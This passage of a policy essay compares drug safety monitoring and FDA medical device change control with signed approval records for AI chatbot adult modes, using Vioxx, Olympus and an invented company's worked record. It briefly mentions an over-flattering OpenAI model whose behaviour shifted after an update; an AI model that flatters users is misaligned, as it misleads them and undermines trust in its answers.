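EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024) sets out the reasons. The committee considered laboratory studies, clinical trials, reports from patients and two studies of electronic health records, one of them conducted by EMA. Neither of the health record studies supported a causal link. The committee decided that the drugs' product information needed no change, but told the manufacturers to keep monitoring and to report anything new. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 23-26 October 2023* (2023) records a similar decision on a different concern about the same drugs,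 thyroid cancer.

*Suicidal tendencies in patients treated with GLP-1 agonists* (2024), in the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm, summarised the suicide review as "risk signal not currently confirmed". The EMA calls a signal "non-confirmed" when regulators decide not to send it to the committee. It calls a signal "refuted" when an assessment can't establish a causal link "at that point in time", so a refuted signal can be raised again. People who search old records need to know which of these happened, because the committee weighed the evidence only if the signal was refuted.

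Drug regulators keep almost as many records of a decision to do nothing as of a decision to add a warning. The tracking system should hold a description of the signal, the timetable, the assessment report and the recommendation. If regulators decline to confirm a signal, they have to enter their justification. EMA also publishes the committee's agendas and recommendations, and a list of every signal the committee has discussed, with links to the minutes.

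The April 2024 highlights attribute the decision to the whole committee and don't mention any disagreement. This is still useful to an investigator, since the committee has known members and clear authority. Outsiders see much less about signals that companies dismiss on their own, because the reasons are in internal files and in reports written for regulators.

### What Merck knew about Vioxx

Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Thousands of patients and families sued. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses documents from the lawsuits to compare what Merck's staff had calculated with what the company told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kronmal had first reviewed the documents for a plaintiff's lawyer, so he wasn't a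 neutral reader, but he and Psaty posted the main ones online for others to check.

Merck had been testing whether rofecoxib could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. Trial 091 enrolled 692 people who probably or possibly had the disease, and trial 078 enrolled 1,457 with mild cognitive impairment. In each trial, some patients took the drug and others took a placebo.

On April 8, 2001, a Merck statistician summarised the deaths in both trials in an internal memo. The statistician used intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in their assigned group even if they stopped taking their pills. After adjustment for age and sex, patients assigned to rofecoxib were dying at about three times the rate of those assigned to placebo (hazard ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77).

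That July, Merck sent the FDA a safety report with different totals. Merck apparently left out deaths that occurred well after patients had stopped treatment, and it concluded that the deaths showed no specific increased risk.

| Count | Deaths on rofecoxib | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal memo, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 (3.2%) | 12 of 1,078 (1.1%) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 (2.7%) | 17 of 1,075 (1.6%) |
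| Kronmal's later analysis of the complete data | 57 of 1,069 (5.3%) | 29 of 1,074 (2.7%) |

Counting only deaths during or soon after treatment excludes deaths that may have nothing to do with the drug, such as one a year after the last pill, but it can also miss deaths among patients who stopped because the drug was making them ill. According to Psaty and Kronmal, Merck's plan for safety data in these trials called for intention-to-treat analysis, which also counts deaths after patients stop treatment. Slides for an internal meeting on November 6, 2001, which added a third trial, number 126, showed more than twice the risk of death on rofecoxib under both methods.

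A month later the FDA asked about the excess deaths in trial 091, and whether the safety board and ethics committees overseeing the research had commented on continuing trial 078. Merck answered that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It said trial 078 had no safety monitoring board and that it had not given the data to the ethics committees, because it did not believe there was a safety issue. The trial continued for about two more years. In the additional follow-up, 20 patients on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo died.

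The medical journal *JAMA* published the analysis together with a second critical paper. Merck said the charges were "false, misleading or lack context", according to American Medical News (2008). Its outside lawyer, Jim Fitzpatrick, said the company had rebutted the allegations in the litigation. KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants* reported that he and a Merck spokesman also said the company had later sent the FDA revised mortality data. Psaty and Kronmal agree that the FDA received the intention-to-treat data in 2003, but say Merck sent them without detailed analysis or comment. The remaining dispute is therefore largely about a two-year delay and how Merck presented the deaths in the meantime.

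Required records helped expose this. Despite its faults, the July 2001 report contained enough information for the FDA to ask the right question within five months. The FDA also had the fuller data a year before Merck withdrew the drug. But outsiders needed lawsuits to compare the April memo with the July report and see what Merck's staff had known when the company reassured the FDA. Someone investigating an approval needs to make that kind of comparison. It was possible here only because the memo still existed years later, which would have been unlikely if the statistician had sent the result in a disappearing chat.

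Psaty and Kronmal had an unusually good paper trail and could show which numbers Merck sent to the FDA, but they attribute the decision about how to count the deaths to the company and don't identify who made it.

These events took place under American law, more than a decade before the current EU regulation, so they don't directly test it. Today a company selling the drug in Europe would probably have to keep the memo and be able to retrieve it, but an inspector would still have to know enough to ask for it.

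### What would carry over to an adult mode

The easiest part of drug safety monitoring to copy is the requirement to name a responsible person. If the law had required xAI to appoint such a person and a deputy, and to tell a regulator who they were, X's safety teams would have known where to send their warnings about Grok. The qualified person at a drug company runs the monitoring but doesn't decide alone whether to sell the medicine. Similarly, the person xAI named would not necessarily be the one who approved the launch, so an adult mode would also need a record of who approved it.

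A log of signals would also be useful, mainly because it would preserve weak ones. OpenAI's testers remarked that the over-flattering model felt slightly off. In a drug company's system, that remark could have been logged as a non-validated signal, with a date and a reason for not pursuing it. Under the European rules, regulators should give special attention to new signals that follow one they have declined to confirm. An AI company with the same rule would have to look again when a second group of testers made a similar complaint.

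If Fernhill had to follow the drug industry's retention rule and closed After Dark in January 2028, it would have to keep the safety decisions until at least January 2038. Storing ten years of users' sexual conversations would be a serious hazard, so the rule should cover the decisions and test results rather than every chat. Drug companies face a milder version of this problem with patients' medical details, and the regulation lets them replace names with pseudonyms where appropriate.

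Drug safety monitoring also relies on regulators' power to suspend or revoke a medicine's authorisation, which gives a company a strong reason to keep its records in order. An AI product's adult mode has no equivalent authorisation for a regulator to withdraw. Fines can partly make up for this, but a company may treat them as a routine expense.

Drug regulators also have agreed terms for thousands of reactions. Nobody has an equivalent for emotional dependence on a chatbot, and a company might record use as loyal when a psychologist would call it compulsive. The type of product is also hard to define. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a case study on chatbots and self-harm that groups general assistants such as ChatGPT, companions such as Replika and voice assistants such as Siri under "conversational AI systems". A count of incidents across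 that category would be little help in estimating the risk of an adult mode. Reports would also need to identify the version, because a chatbot changes far more often than a drug tablet of a given strength.

Doctors are the other missing part. They often know what a patient is taking and can consider other causes, but they may never ask about chatbots, and a teenager who got past an age check has an obvious reason not to mention them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, proposes adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which the public and health workers report suspected side effects, to cover mental health harms from AI. It also recommends that developers give users and their families a way to report harmful model behaviour. Secure conversation logs could help investigators afterwards, as a flight recorder does. Families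 might catch cases that doctors miss, though they may find it harder to judge whether the chatbot was the cause.

*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on feedback loops between chatbots and mental illness, calls for companies to monitor these risks after release whether or not they intend a model for clinical use. This would cover erotic companions, which companies will not describe as medical products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a broader case for adverse event reporting in AI, citing American systems for drugs, vaccines, aircraft and cars. It calls such reporting a "critical first step" towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation.

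These proposals would give regulators better evidence of harm, some of it before a lawsuit. A regulator could learn from a reporting scheme that teenagers were getting into After Dark. To find out who had accepted that risk, the regulator would still need a record that Fernhill made before the launch, like those medical device makers keep when they change a product.

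## How medical device makers approve and record changes

Before a US medical device maker changes the software in a heart monitor, someone at the company must approve the change, and a government inspector can later ask to see the record. This approval is part of change control, a procedure that requires the company to describe, assess, approve and record each change before it takes effect. The main US requirements are in Part 820 of the federal food and drug regulations, which the FDA enforces. On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of Part 820's text with an international standard, ISO 13485.

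A device maker can often decide that a change needs no outside review, but it has to write down why. An AI company makes much the same decision when it treats a new mode as an ordinary feature.

### From a proposed change to a signed entry

The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), uses a hypothetical surgical robot to show how the steps work. Two sets of sensors track the robot's movements, and the robot stops if their readings differ by more than a set amount. It sometimes stops when nothing is wrong, so the maker wants to allow a bigger difference.

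The engineers first describe the change, including the old setting, the new one and the software version. They then judge how it could affect safety and the robot's intended use, the medical purpose for which the company sells it. If a part fails, the tip of the surgical instrument could now travel further inside a patient before the robot stops. After that, verification tests check that the software meets its written specification, and validation tests check that the device still does what its users need. Reviewers examine the results, and the company can release the change only after someone with authority approves it.

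A company can't avoid these steps by calling a change a "bug fix", "patch" or "tweak", because the FDA counts all of these as design changes. If a device maker's employee altered a product without asking anyone, as an xAI employee did with Grok's system prompt in February 2025, the company would probably be breaking the rule.

Until February 2026, Part 820 specified what the record of a changed document had to contain. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists five items:

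1. a description of the change
2. the documents it affects
3. the signature of whoever approved it
4. the date of approval
5. the date the change takes effect

The wording was the same in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Document controls* (2025).

An entry like this would have answered the regulator's question about Fernhill's adult mode, because it would have included the approver's signature that the engineer's ticket lacked. Requiring two dates also helps, because an approval dated after the change took effect would show that the paperwork was late. The five items don't include test results or objections. An investigator would have to look for those in the design records, so the entry works best as an index to the rest of the file.

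The old rule also required someone from the department or organisation that had approved the original document to approve any revision, unless the company had specifically designated someone else. Under that rule, anyone adding examples to Meta's chatbot standards would have needed approval from the departments that had approved the original standards, or from a substitute Meta had designated.

Staff need to know about an approved change, or they may keep using the old version. In training material on the rule, the FDA said it had seen many cases in which makers corrected a document but didn't tell the people using it soon enough, and produced defective devices as a result.

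### Signatures on a screen

Most companies now keep these records electronically. A separate regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, sets conditions for electronic signatures. According to MasterControl's *Medical Device Document Control Software*, this regulation works "in tandem" with Part 820.

Under Part 11, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. This last requirement would settle a common argument about whether a chat message counts as approval. When Fernhill's product lead typed "sounds like we're good for Thursday", he might have been approving the launch or just repeating what he thought the meeting had decided.

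The company must check a person's identity before giving them an electronic signature, and may never reassign it to someone else. It must link each signature to its record so that nobody can copy it onto another record. The system must keep a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted what, and the company must keep this log for as long as it keeps the record. New entries may not hide old ones. These requirements would prevent the confusion over versions of linked documents at Uber.

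### What changed in February 2026

Regulators in many other countries already use the ISO 13485 standard for device makers, and the FDA adopted it to bring American requirements into line with theirs. Where the standard conflicts with US law, US law prevails, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The FDA also kept or added a few provisions of its own, as NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026) explains.

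The table compares the old rule with the standard on the points that matter for an approval record.

| Point | Part 820 before February 2, 2026 | Part 820 with ISO 13485 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a design change | Identify, document, validate or verify, and review it | Also determine its significance for function, performance, usability, safety, legal requirements and intended use |
| Timing of approval | Before the change takes effect | Before the change takes effect |
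| Who approves a changed document | The function that approved the original, unless the maker designates another | The original function, or a designated one with access to the relevant background information |
| What the record contains | The five listed items | For a design change, the change, its review and any necessary actions |
| How long the maker keeps it | The device's expected life, and at least two years after release | The device's lifetime as the maker defines it, and at least two years after release |
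| Internal audits and management reviews | Exempt from routine FDA inspection | Open to FDA inspection |

ISO 13485 doesn't repeat the five items, so its text is less useful as a template for an AI company. Its assessment is stricter because the maker must consider usability and intended use as well as safety. A substitute approver must also have access to the background information. If Fernhill had followed that rule, nobody could have approved After Dark without access to the warning about age prediction. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the companion guidance for all kinds of device, calls the two sets of requirements "substantially similar" overall.

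The retention rule would work less well for software that changes quickly. The maker of a hospital scanner with an expected life of ten years keeps the records for ten years. If an AI company defined the lifetime of a chatbot version as six months, it would have to keep the file for only the two-year minimum, which is shorter than the periods in the Digital Services Act and in European drug law.

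### The letter to file

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. The maker needs a new clearance before selling a changed version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in intended use.

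If the maker decides that a change doesn't meet this test, it writes down its reasoning and keeps the document on file. The industry calls this document a "letter to file". The maker doesn't send it to anyone, but the FDA can ask to see it during an inspection.

The guidance on software changes sets out four questions to help the maker decide:

1. Is the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker can usually just file its reasoning.
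2. Does the change only return the software to the specification the FDA last cleared? If so, a note in the file is again likely to be enough.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't effectively control, or does it require new or altered safeguards against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new clearance.
4. Could the change significantly affect the device's clinical functions, or performance that is directly tied to its intended use? If so, it probably needs a new clearance.

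If the first two questions don't settle the matter and the answer to both of the last two is no, the maker considers additional factors, such as whether it has completely rewritten a core algorithm. If none of these factors matters, the maker files its analysis. The guidance is not binding, but the underlying regulation is.

Widening the robot's tolerance fails the third question. The maker has analysed the new limit and found it safe, but the original limit was one of the safeguards in the version the FDA cleared, so changing it requires a new clearance. In a second version of the example, the maker keeps the limit and improves how the software calculates movement. The robot makes fewer unnecessary stops and still meets the original specification, so this change passes the third question. In another FDA example, the maker of a dialysis machine can normally add a "snooze" button for a low-risk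 alarm with a note in the file.

Fernhill's age prediction is a comparable safeguard. If adults complained that the software kept mistaking them for teenagers, Fernhill could lower the amount of evidence it needs before treating someone as an adult. That would let more teenagers in, so it resembles the wider tolerance. Fernhill could instead improve the software so that it recognised more adults without admitting more teenagers, which resembles the better calculation. The release notes could describe either change as "fewer false age checks", but only lowering the evidence requirement would relax the safeguard.

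Several other FDA instructions would make it harder to approve a permissive mode a little at a time. The maker has to compare each changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, so several small changes can together require a new clearance even if none would alone. It has to assess simultaneous changes separately and together. It may have to reconsider a decision if tests produce unexpected results, but it must seek clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety even if the test results are good.

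The FDA recognises that ordinary statistical methods can't estimate the probability of a software failure. If the maker can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. Google's Gemini filters, by contrast, ignore severity.

The weakness of a letter to file is that the company that wants to release the change also decides whether anyone else will review it. But the company has to record its reasons, and the FDA may see them later even without an inspection. When a maker next applies for clearance of the device, it should also describe earlier changes that it would have documented in its original application. At an AI company, a manager who decides that a mode doesn't need review may never have to explain why to anyone.

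### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Makers of AI software may want to retrain it often, but if every significant improvement needed a new submission, patients could wait months for a better version. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise a set of future changes when it reviews the device.

Under the FDA's guidance, a predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA issued the guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The 2024 version stayed close to the earlier draft but widened the title from machine learning to AI in general (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

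Suppose a company sells software that finds suspicious spots on lung scans from one brand of scanner. In its plan, it proposes to retrain the software for a second brand and commits to testing it on a fixed set of scans, with a minimum detection rate of 95% and a maximum rate of false alarms. If the retrained software meets both limits, the company can release it without another submission, but it still has to record the change in its quality system. If the software finds only 93% of the spots, the company can't release it under the plan.

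The company also couldn't use the plan to start diagnosing heart disease, because the planned changes have to keep the device within its intended use. A vague promise to "improve performance" wouldn't work either, since the FDA wants specific modifications that the maker can test. If the company makes a change outside the plan or doesn't follow the plan's method, it has to go back to the ordinary test and may need a new clearance. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* says the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help makers tell which changes a plan covers.

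These plans are a better model than the letter to file for a product like Grok, whose app at one point got a new build every few days. Nobody could fully review every build, but an approver could set limits and sign them once. OpenAI aimed to predict age better before launching an adult mode. A plan would have replaced that aim with a required error rate, measured on a specified group of test accounts.

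The FDA's public online database shows whether the agency has authorised a plan for a device cleared through a 510(k). Outsiders usually can't see the whole plan, but they know the FDA has a copy. The public has no similar way to check whether an AI company has set conditions for its next adult feature.

### Olympus and the sealed channel

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through a patient's mouth to the top of the small intestine. A small lever at the tip, called the elevator, directs their instruments. Hospitals use the same scope on many patients and have to clean it thoroughly each time, but bacteria around the elevator can survive the cleaning.

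In 2010 the Japanese company Olympus began selling a redesigned model, the TJF-Q180V, in the United States. Olympus had sealed a part that hospitals had found hard to disinfect, according to Fierce Pharma's *As 'superbug' reports increase*. It did not ask for a new clearance, maintaining that FDA policy didn't require one for this kind of change to an already approved device.

The FDA didn't notice until late 2013 or early 2014, its spokeswoman Karen Riley told CNN. "Why didn't we notice it? I don't know," she said, as MassDevice reported. The FDA then asked Olympus to apply. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database (2016) shows that the agency received the application on November 3, 2014.

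By then, hospitals had reported serious infections. In January 2016, Democratic staff of the Senate health committee reported in *Preventable Tragedies* that closed-channel duodenoscopes, which have a sealed elevator channel, were linked to at least 25 outbreaks of antibiotic-resistant infections between 2012 and spring 2015. The infections sickened at least 250 patients worldwide. Olympus scopes accounted for 19 of the outbreaks, according to Senator Patty Murray's office (*Following New Reports of Drug-Resistant Outbreak, Sen. Murray Calls on Olympus*). The total may have been higher, since the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform later obtained an FDA document pointing to more cases (*FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported*, 2016).

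Olympus had some room to argue about the rule. The FDA has acknowledged that it and device makers sometimes disagreed about the meaning of words such as "significant", and in 2010 they were still working from guidance written in 1997. But Riley said that Olympus had "clearly made these modifications to make the device safer". Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, a change intended to significantly improve a device's safety, for example by reducing a known risk, will probably need a new clearance. A change meant to make a device safer can also make it more dangerous, and its designers may be the least likely to suspect this.

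It is much less clear that the missing clearance caused the infections. In March 2015 the FDA said it had "no evidence" of a connection, and that patients had become infected after procedures with scopes from all three manufacturers. It left the Olympus model on sale because removing it could have caused a shortage of scopes for a procedure that American doctors performed about 500,000 times a year (FDA's *Updated Information for Healthcare Providers Regarding Duodenoscopes* (2015)). A review in 2010 might or might not have found the problem.

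Later events also show the limits of review. On January 15, 2016, more than 14 months after receiving the application, the FDA cleared a version with a new seal. Olympus recalled the old scopes to replace the mechanism. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Evis Exera II Duodenovideoscope Olympus TJFQ180V* (2016) lists 4,436 devices and gives the cause as "No Marketing Application". In April 2017, Senator Murray wrote to Olympus about a new outbreak at a hospital outside the United States, in which five patients fell ill and one died. The scope involved had reportedly received the same or similar repairs.

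Olympus pleaded guilty in December 2018 to charges over its failure to file required reports in 2012 and 2013 on three groups of infections in Europe, the largest involving about 22 patients at a Dutch hospital. The charges did not concern the missing clearance. In the summer of 2012, Olympus had also received an independent expert's report that the scope's tip had cracks and crevices that could harbour bacteria. The company paid $85 million, according to the Justice Department's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty*. Hisao Yabe, its top regulatory official at the time, pleaded guilty to one count and admitted responsibility for the failure to report the Dutch infections.

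Prosecutors could therefore attribute the missing reports to a person whose job included filing them. The FDA's public records on the scope don't identify who at Olympus decided in 2010 that the redesign needed no clearance. The plea agreement also required Olympus to review how it had classified its endoscopes of this kind and brought them to market, and required its president and board to certify reviews of that work. Executives who know they will have to certify a decision like the one in 2010 have a strong reason to check that someone recorded it.

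### Where the comparison breaks

The device rules show that companies can record routine changes, including small software fixes, in a fixed form, and can explain in writing why they think a change needs no outside review. AI companies already keep code histories and test results, so adding a signed entry for each permissive mode would probably take little extra work.

Much of the device test depends on intended use, and a general chatbot has no narrow purpose to compare a change with. If a company says its product is for conversation, erotica is arguably just another topic. The company could define a purpose for the mode itself, such as "written sexual fiction for verified adults". Adding images or weakening the age check would then clearly be a change. But companies would have a reason to define the purpose as broadly as they could, and no agency reviews their wording before launch, whereas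 the FDA does so for devices that need its clearance.

The FDA's definition of significant harm would also exclude some of the concerns about adult modes. It covers injury or impairment that needs professional medical care, permanent impairment, and death. The suicides that worried one of OpenAI's advisers would count, but compulsive use or a lost friendship often wouldn't. A company that copied the definition could record those two harms as minor risks and launch without further review.

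The other main difference is what regulators can enforce. The European Commission can examine X's files, but no law requires X to keep an entry with five set items, so officials can't treat a missing signature as a violation in itself. The FDA can ask a device maker for a specific record and hold the company responsible if it is missing. Even so, Olympus sold its redesigned scope for more than three years before anyone at the agency noticed it had no clearance.

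## A worked approval record for an adult mode, and the objections to requiring one

An approval record for an adult mode could fit on one page. The example below is for Wexcombe, an invented company whose chatbot is about as popular as ChatGPT, because Fernhill's storytelling app is too small for the figures in the OpenAI reporting to apply. The first fields and the dated signature follow medical device makers' change records, and the follow-up duties and long retention period come from drug safety monitoring.

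| Field | Wexcombe's entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Adults who turn on "Adult Fiction" can get written sexual stories and roleplay that the default refuses. Text only, United States only. Model 4.1, mode version 1.0. |
| Excluded content | Sexual content involving minors or real people; sexual violence; images and audio; characters that remember the user between conversations. |
| Evidence | Age prediction, tested on accounts with confirmed ages, classed 400 of 20,000 minors as adults (2%) and 1,200 of 20,000 adults as minors (6%). Testers tried 50,000 times to get excluded content and succeeded 11 times, never with content involving minors. Engineers fixed and retested all 11. |
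| Residual risk | In a typical week, about 100,000 users under 18 may have the mode turned on. Nobody knows what share would come to harm, or how many adults would become emotionally dependent. |
| Objections and answers | Head of well-being research: wait for a six-month study of dependence. Answer: refused; the study will start at launch. Age-check analyst: the share of teenagers who would turn the mode on is a guess. Answer: agreed; test it before the review. |
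| Approver | Ines Varga, chief product officer, using authority the chief executive delegated on January 11, 2027. "I have read the evidence and the objections, and I accept the residual risk stated here." Signed March 2, 2027; takes effect March 9. |
| Conditions for suspension | A monthly age test finds more than 3% of minors classed as adults, or the mode produces any sexual content involving a minor. The safety manager on duty can switch the mode off without asking the approver. |
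| Review date | June 7, 2027. The approval lapses if nobody has signed a review by then. |
| Retention period | Ten years after the mode closes. |
| Second copy | Wexcombe's outside auditor, who received it on March 2, 2027. |

Varga rejected the first objection, and the page records that plainly. If the form allowed only resolved objections, someone would have to soften this one until it looked resolved.

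The page also needs links to earlier decisions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that a record should cover the ones that made the release inevitable. At xAI, one of these was probably the decision, made before Spicy launched, to let staff label sexual material.

### The number the approver accepts

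The residual-risk entry multiplies the number of underage weekly users by the share the software classes as adults, and then by the share of those who turn the mode on. With the 100 million underage users and 12% error rate reported for ChatGPT, and an invented 5% for the last share, the sum is:

100,000,000 × 0.12 × 0.05 = 600,000

At that error rate, 12 million minors could reach the switch. An error rate of 2% would reduce this to 2 million, of whom 100,000 would turn the mode on.

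| Share of minors classed as adults | Minors who could reach the switch | If 5% turn it on | If 20% turn it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 million | 600,000 | 2.4 million |
| 2% | 2 million | 100,000 | 400,000 |

The last column shows why the analyst objected. The invented 5% affects the result as much as the measured error rate does, and it could easily be too low, because teenagers who want the mode have a reason to behave like adults online.

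The calculation also assumes that the test accounts resemble real users, that there is no second check at the switch, and that the software keeps making the same mistakes about the same people. If the software instead re-estimated every user's age monthly and its errors were independent, a 2% error rate would let about 22% of minors through at least once in a year (1 − 0.98¹²). Real errors probably repeat for the same accounts, so the true figure should be between 2% and 22%.

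If Wexcombe's first test had found an error rate of 12%, Varga would have had to sign a page accepting 600,000 underage users or wait for better software. She could have signed at either error rate if the entry had said only that "some minors may gain access despite industry-standard safeguards". OpenAI's public response to the 12% report was about as vague as that.

The page also gives the share of adults classed as minors, because a stricter check burdens them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in ChatGPT's teen mode, some of whom felt that proving their age invaded their privacy.

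Checking the estimate after launch would be harder. If 20 million people used the mode and 100,000 of them were minors, a random check of 10,000 users should find about 50 minors. But teenagers asked to prove their age might stop using the mode, and the check would then undercount them.

### Whether a duty to write changes what people do

There is little direct research on approval records at AI companies. The closest experiment concerns reading a document rather than writing one. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine learning engineers a facial recognition problem and a set of training images. Eleven, chosen at random, also got a datasheet describing the images' origins and limitations. Seven of those 11 raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. With so few participants, this difference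 could easily be due to chance. One engineer who had the datasheet didn't read it, and mentioned no ethical issue even when Boyd asked directly.

The best evidence comes from policing. In March 2013 the New York Police Department ordered officers to give their supervisors a written explanation of every stop of a criminal suspect. Officers already had to record details in their notebooks, but did not have to hand those notes in after each shift. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo analysed about 830,000 stops for suspected weapon possession between 2008 and 2015.

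Before the order, about 3.5% of these stops produced a weapon. The rate immediately rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Officers made up to 120 fewer of these stops a day, while the number that produced a weapon held steady at first. A decline in stops in 2012 had not improved the rate, which makes it more likely that the new duty was responsible. One officer recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now." Mummolo found no immediate rise in homicides, but also no evidence that the order closed the racial gap in how often officers found a weapon.

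This suggests that a written reason changes conduct mainly when somebody with authority will read it. The effect might be smaller for launch decisions than for street stops, because executives approve far fewer launches than police make stops and have more money at stake.

The evidence from medicine is similar but less consistent. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a small pilot trial in which software asked clinicians to justify certain antibiotic prescriptions. Other clinicians could see the answer in the patient's record, and if the prescriber typed nothing, the software entered "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". The pilot found no significant effect on its main measure.

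A larger trial had better results while clinicians were required to give a justification. According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, the rate of inappropriate prescribing was 6.1% among those clinicians, compared with 14% in the control clinics. A year after the requirement ended, the rates were 10.2% and 12%, so the gap had narrowed from about 8 points to 2. These comparisons don't adjust for each group's starting rate. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials involving children, also found that accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

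Wexcombe could copy the default text. If nobody filled in the objections field, the software would enter "No objections were sought", and the approver would have to sign below it.

Jennings and Rubado, in *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, found fewer fatal police shootings in departments that required a report whenever an officer pointed a gun without firing. This suggests the requirement helps but can't establish cause, because those departments may be more careful in other ways too. In an article for Good Authority, Jennings and Rubado wrote that about 46% of agencies had a rule on reporting drawn guns in 2013.

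*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later. By then, researchers increasingly had to register in advance what they would measure, which made it harder to pick a favorable result afterwards. Other research practices also changed, so registration may explain only part of the drop. The equivalent for an adult mode is to write down the 3% limit before launch, when nobody knows whether the mode will exceed it.

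### Evidence for the other side's lawyers

Companies have some reason to fear that jurors would punish them for an honest record. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a case about a car accident. Participants were more likely to award punitive damages when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost before rejecting a safety improvement, even if the analysis was sound. They also awarded more when the company had placed a higher value on human life. Jurors may use a large number in the company's own papers as a starting point for their award, and a plaintiff's lawyer would show them Wexcombe's 100,000.

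Staff may respond to a required approval record by writing less. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners for *Accountability Capture* and found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping imposed by accountability rules. *Accountability Capture* also warns that such records can expose information about people who work with a system or are subject to it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a record defends a reasonable decision that turned out badly. That may be true before an expert regulator, but it is wrong about juries, because Viscusi's participants punished companies for sound analysis. In a later experiment, which Viscusi describes in *Punitive Damages*, the size of the award varied with how the company's analysis was presented, so careful wording might help a little.

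In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found the original result unsurprising after the controversy over Ford's decision, based on a cost-benefit analysis, to reject an $11 safety change to the Pinto. Jurors may object mainly to a company putting a price on lives. Wexcombe's page contains no such price, so Viscusi's results may not fully apply to it.

A better reply is that a company without a formal record still leaves evidence. New Mexico's lawyers could quote "Mark decision" from a chat between Meta employees. A signed page explaining why Zuckerberg rejected parental controls might have looked better or worse than that chat, and a company deciding what to write today can't know which.

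Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only a supervisor see who had objected, which should protect junior staff. Legislators could go further and keep approval records out of damages suits, as American law does with the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the causes of crashes. That would encourage candour, but an injured teenager's family would lose some of its best evidence.

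### Speed, box-ticking and cost

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports that development teams often sacrifice good documentation to reach the market quickly. They would probably do the same with approval records if every weekly build needed a new page.

But Varga's approval can work like a device maker's predetermined change control plan, covering later builds as long as the age test result stays under 3% and nobody changes the excluded content, the audience or the safeguards. The antibiotic software had similar limits. Clinicians didn't have to enter anything if they cancelled the prescription or if the patient had a chronic condition that the guidelines exempted. This answers the objection only if the tests run automatically on each build. Otherwise an update could change how the mode behaves without anyone noticing, as happened with OpenAI's over-flattering model.

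The worry about box-ticking is harder to answer. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) found that the standard documents developers publish about their models mostly covered capabilities and reliability, and tended to overlook fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. A company could fill in Wexcombe's form just as selectively.

The results of using a simple form can vary widely, as they have in surgery. *Surgical checklists* reports that the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist reduced deaths in major surgery by 47% and complications by 36%. But deaths in Ontario hospitals fell by only 8.5%, which was not statistically significant, according to *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*. That study itself found a 62% reduction in heart surgery. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found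 no consistent benefit. Many of these studies are before-and-after comparisons, so some of the variation may be unrelated to how seriously surgeons took the checklist.

Specific questions help somewhat. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* found that some groups of developers recorded test results and unsuitable uses more systematically, and suggested that explicit requirements might be one reason. A form that asks for a number makes it harder to be vague. But Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company can log a real objection after the decision to make it look as if somebody considered it in time. A time-stamped system would reveal a late entry, but not an approver who had stopped reading. These measures are only a partial answer, and they depend on an outside reader who asks questions.

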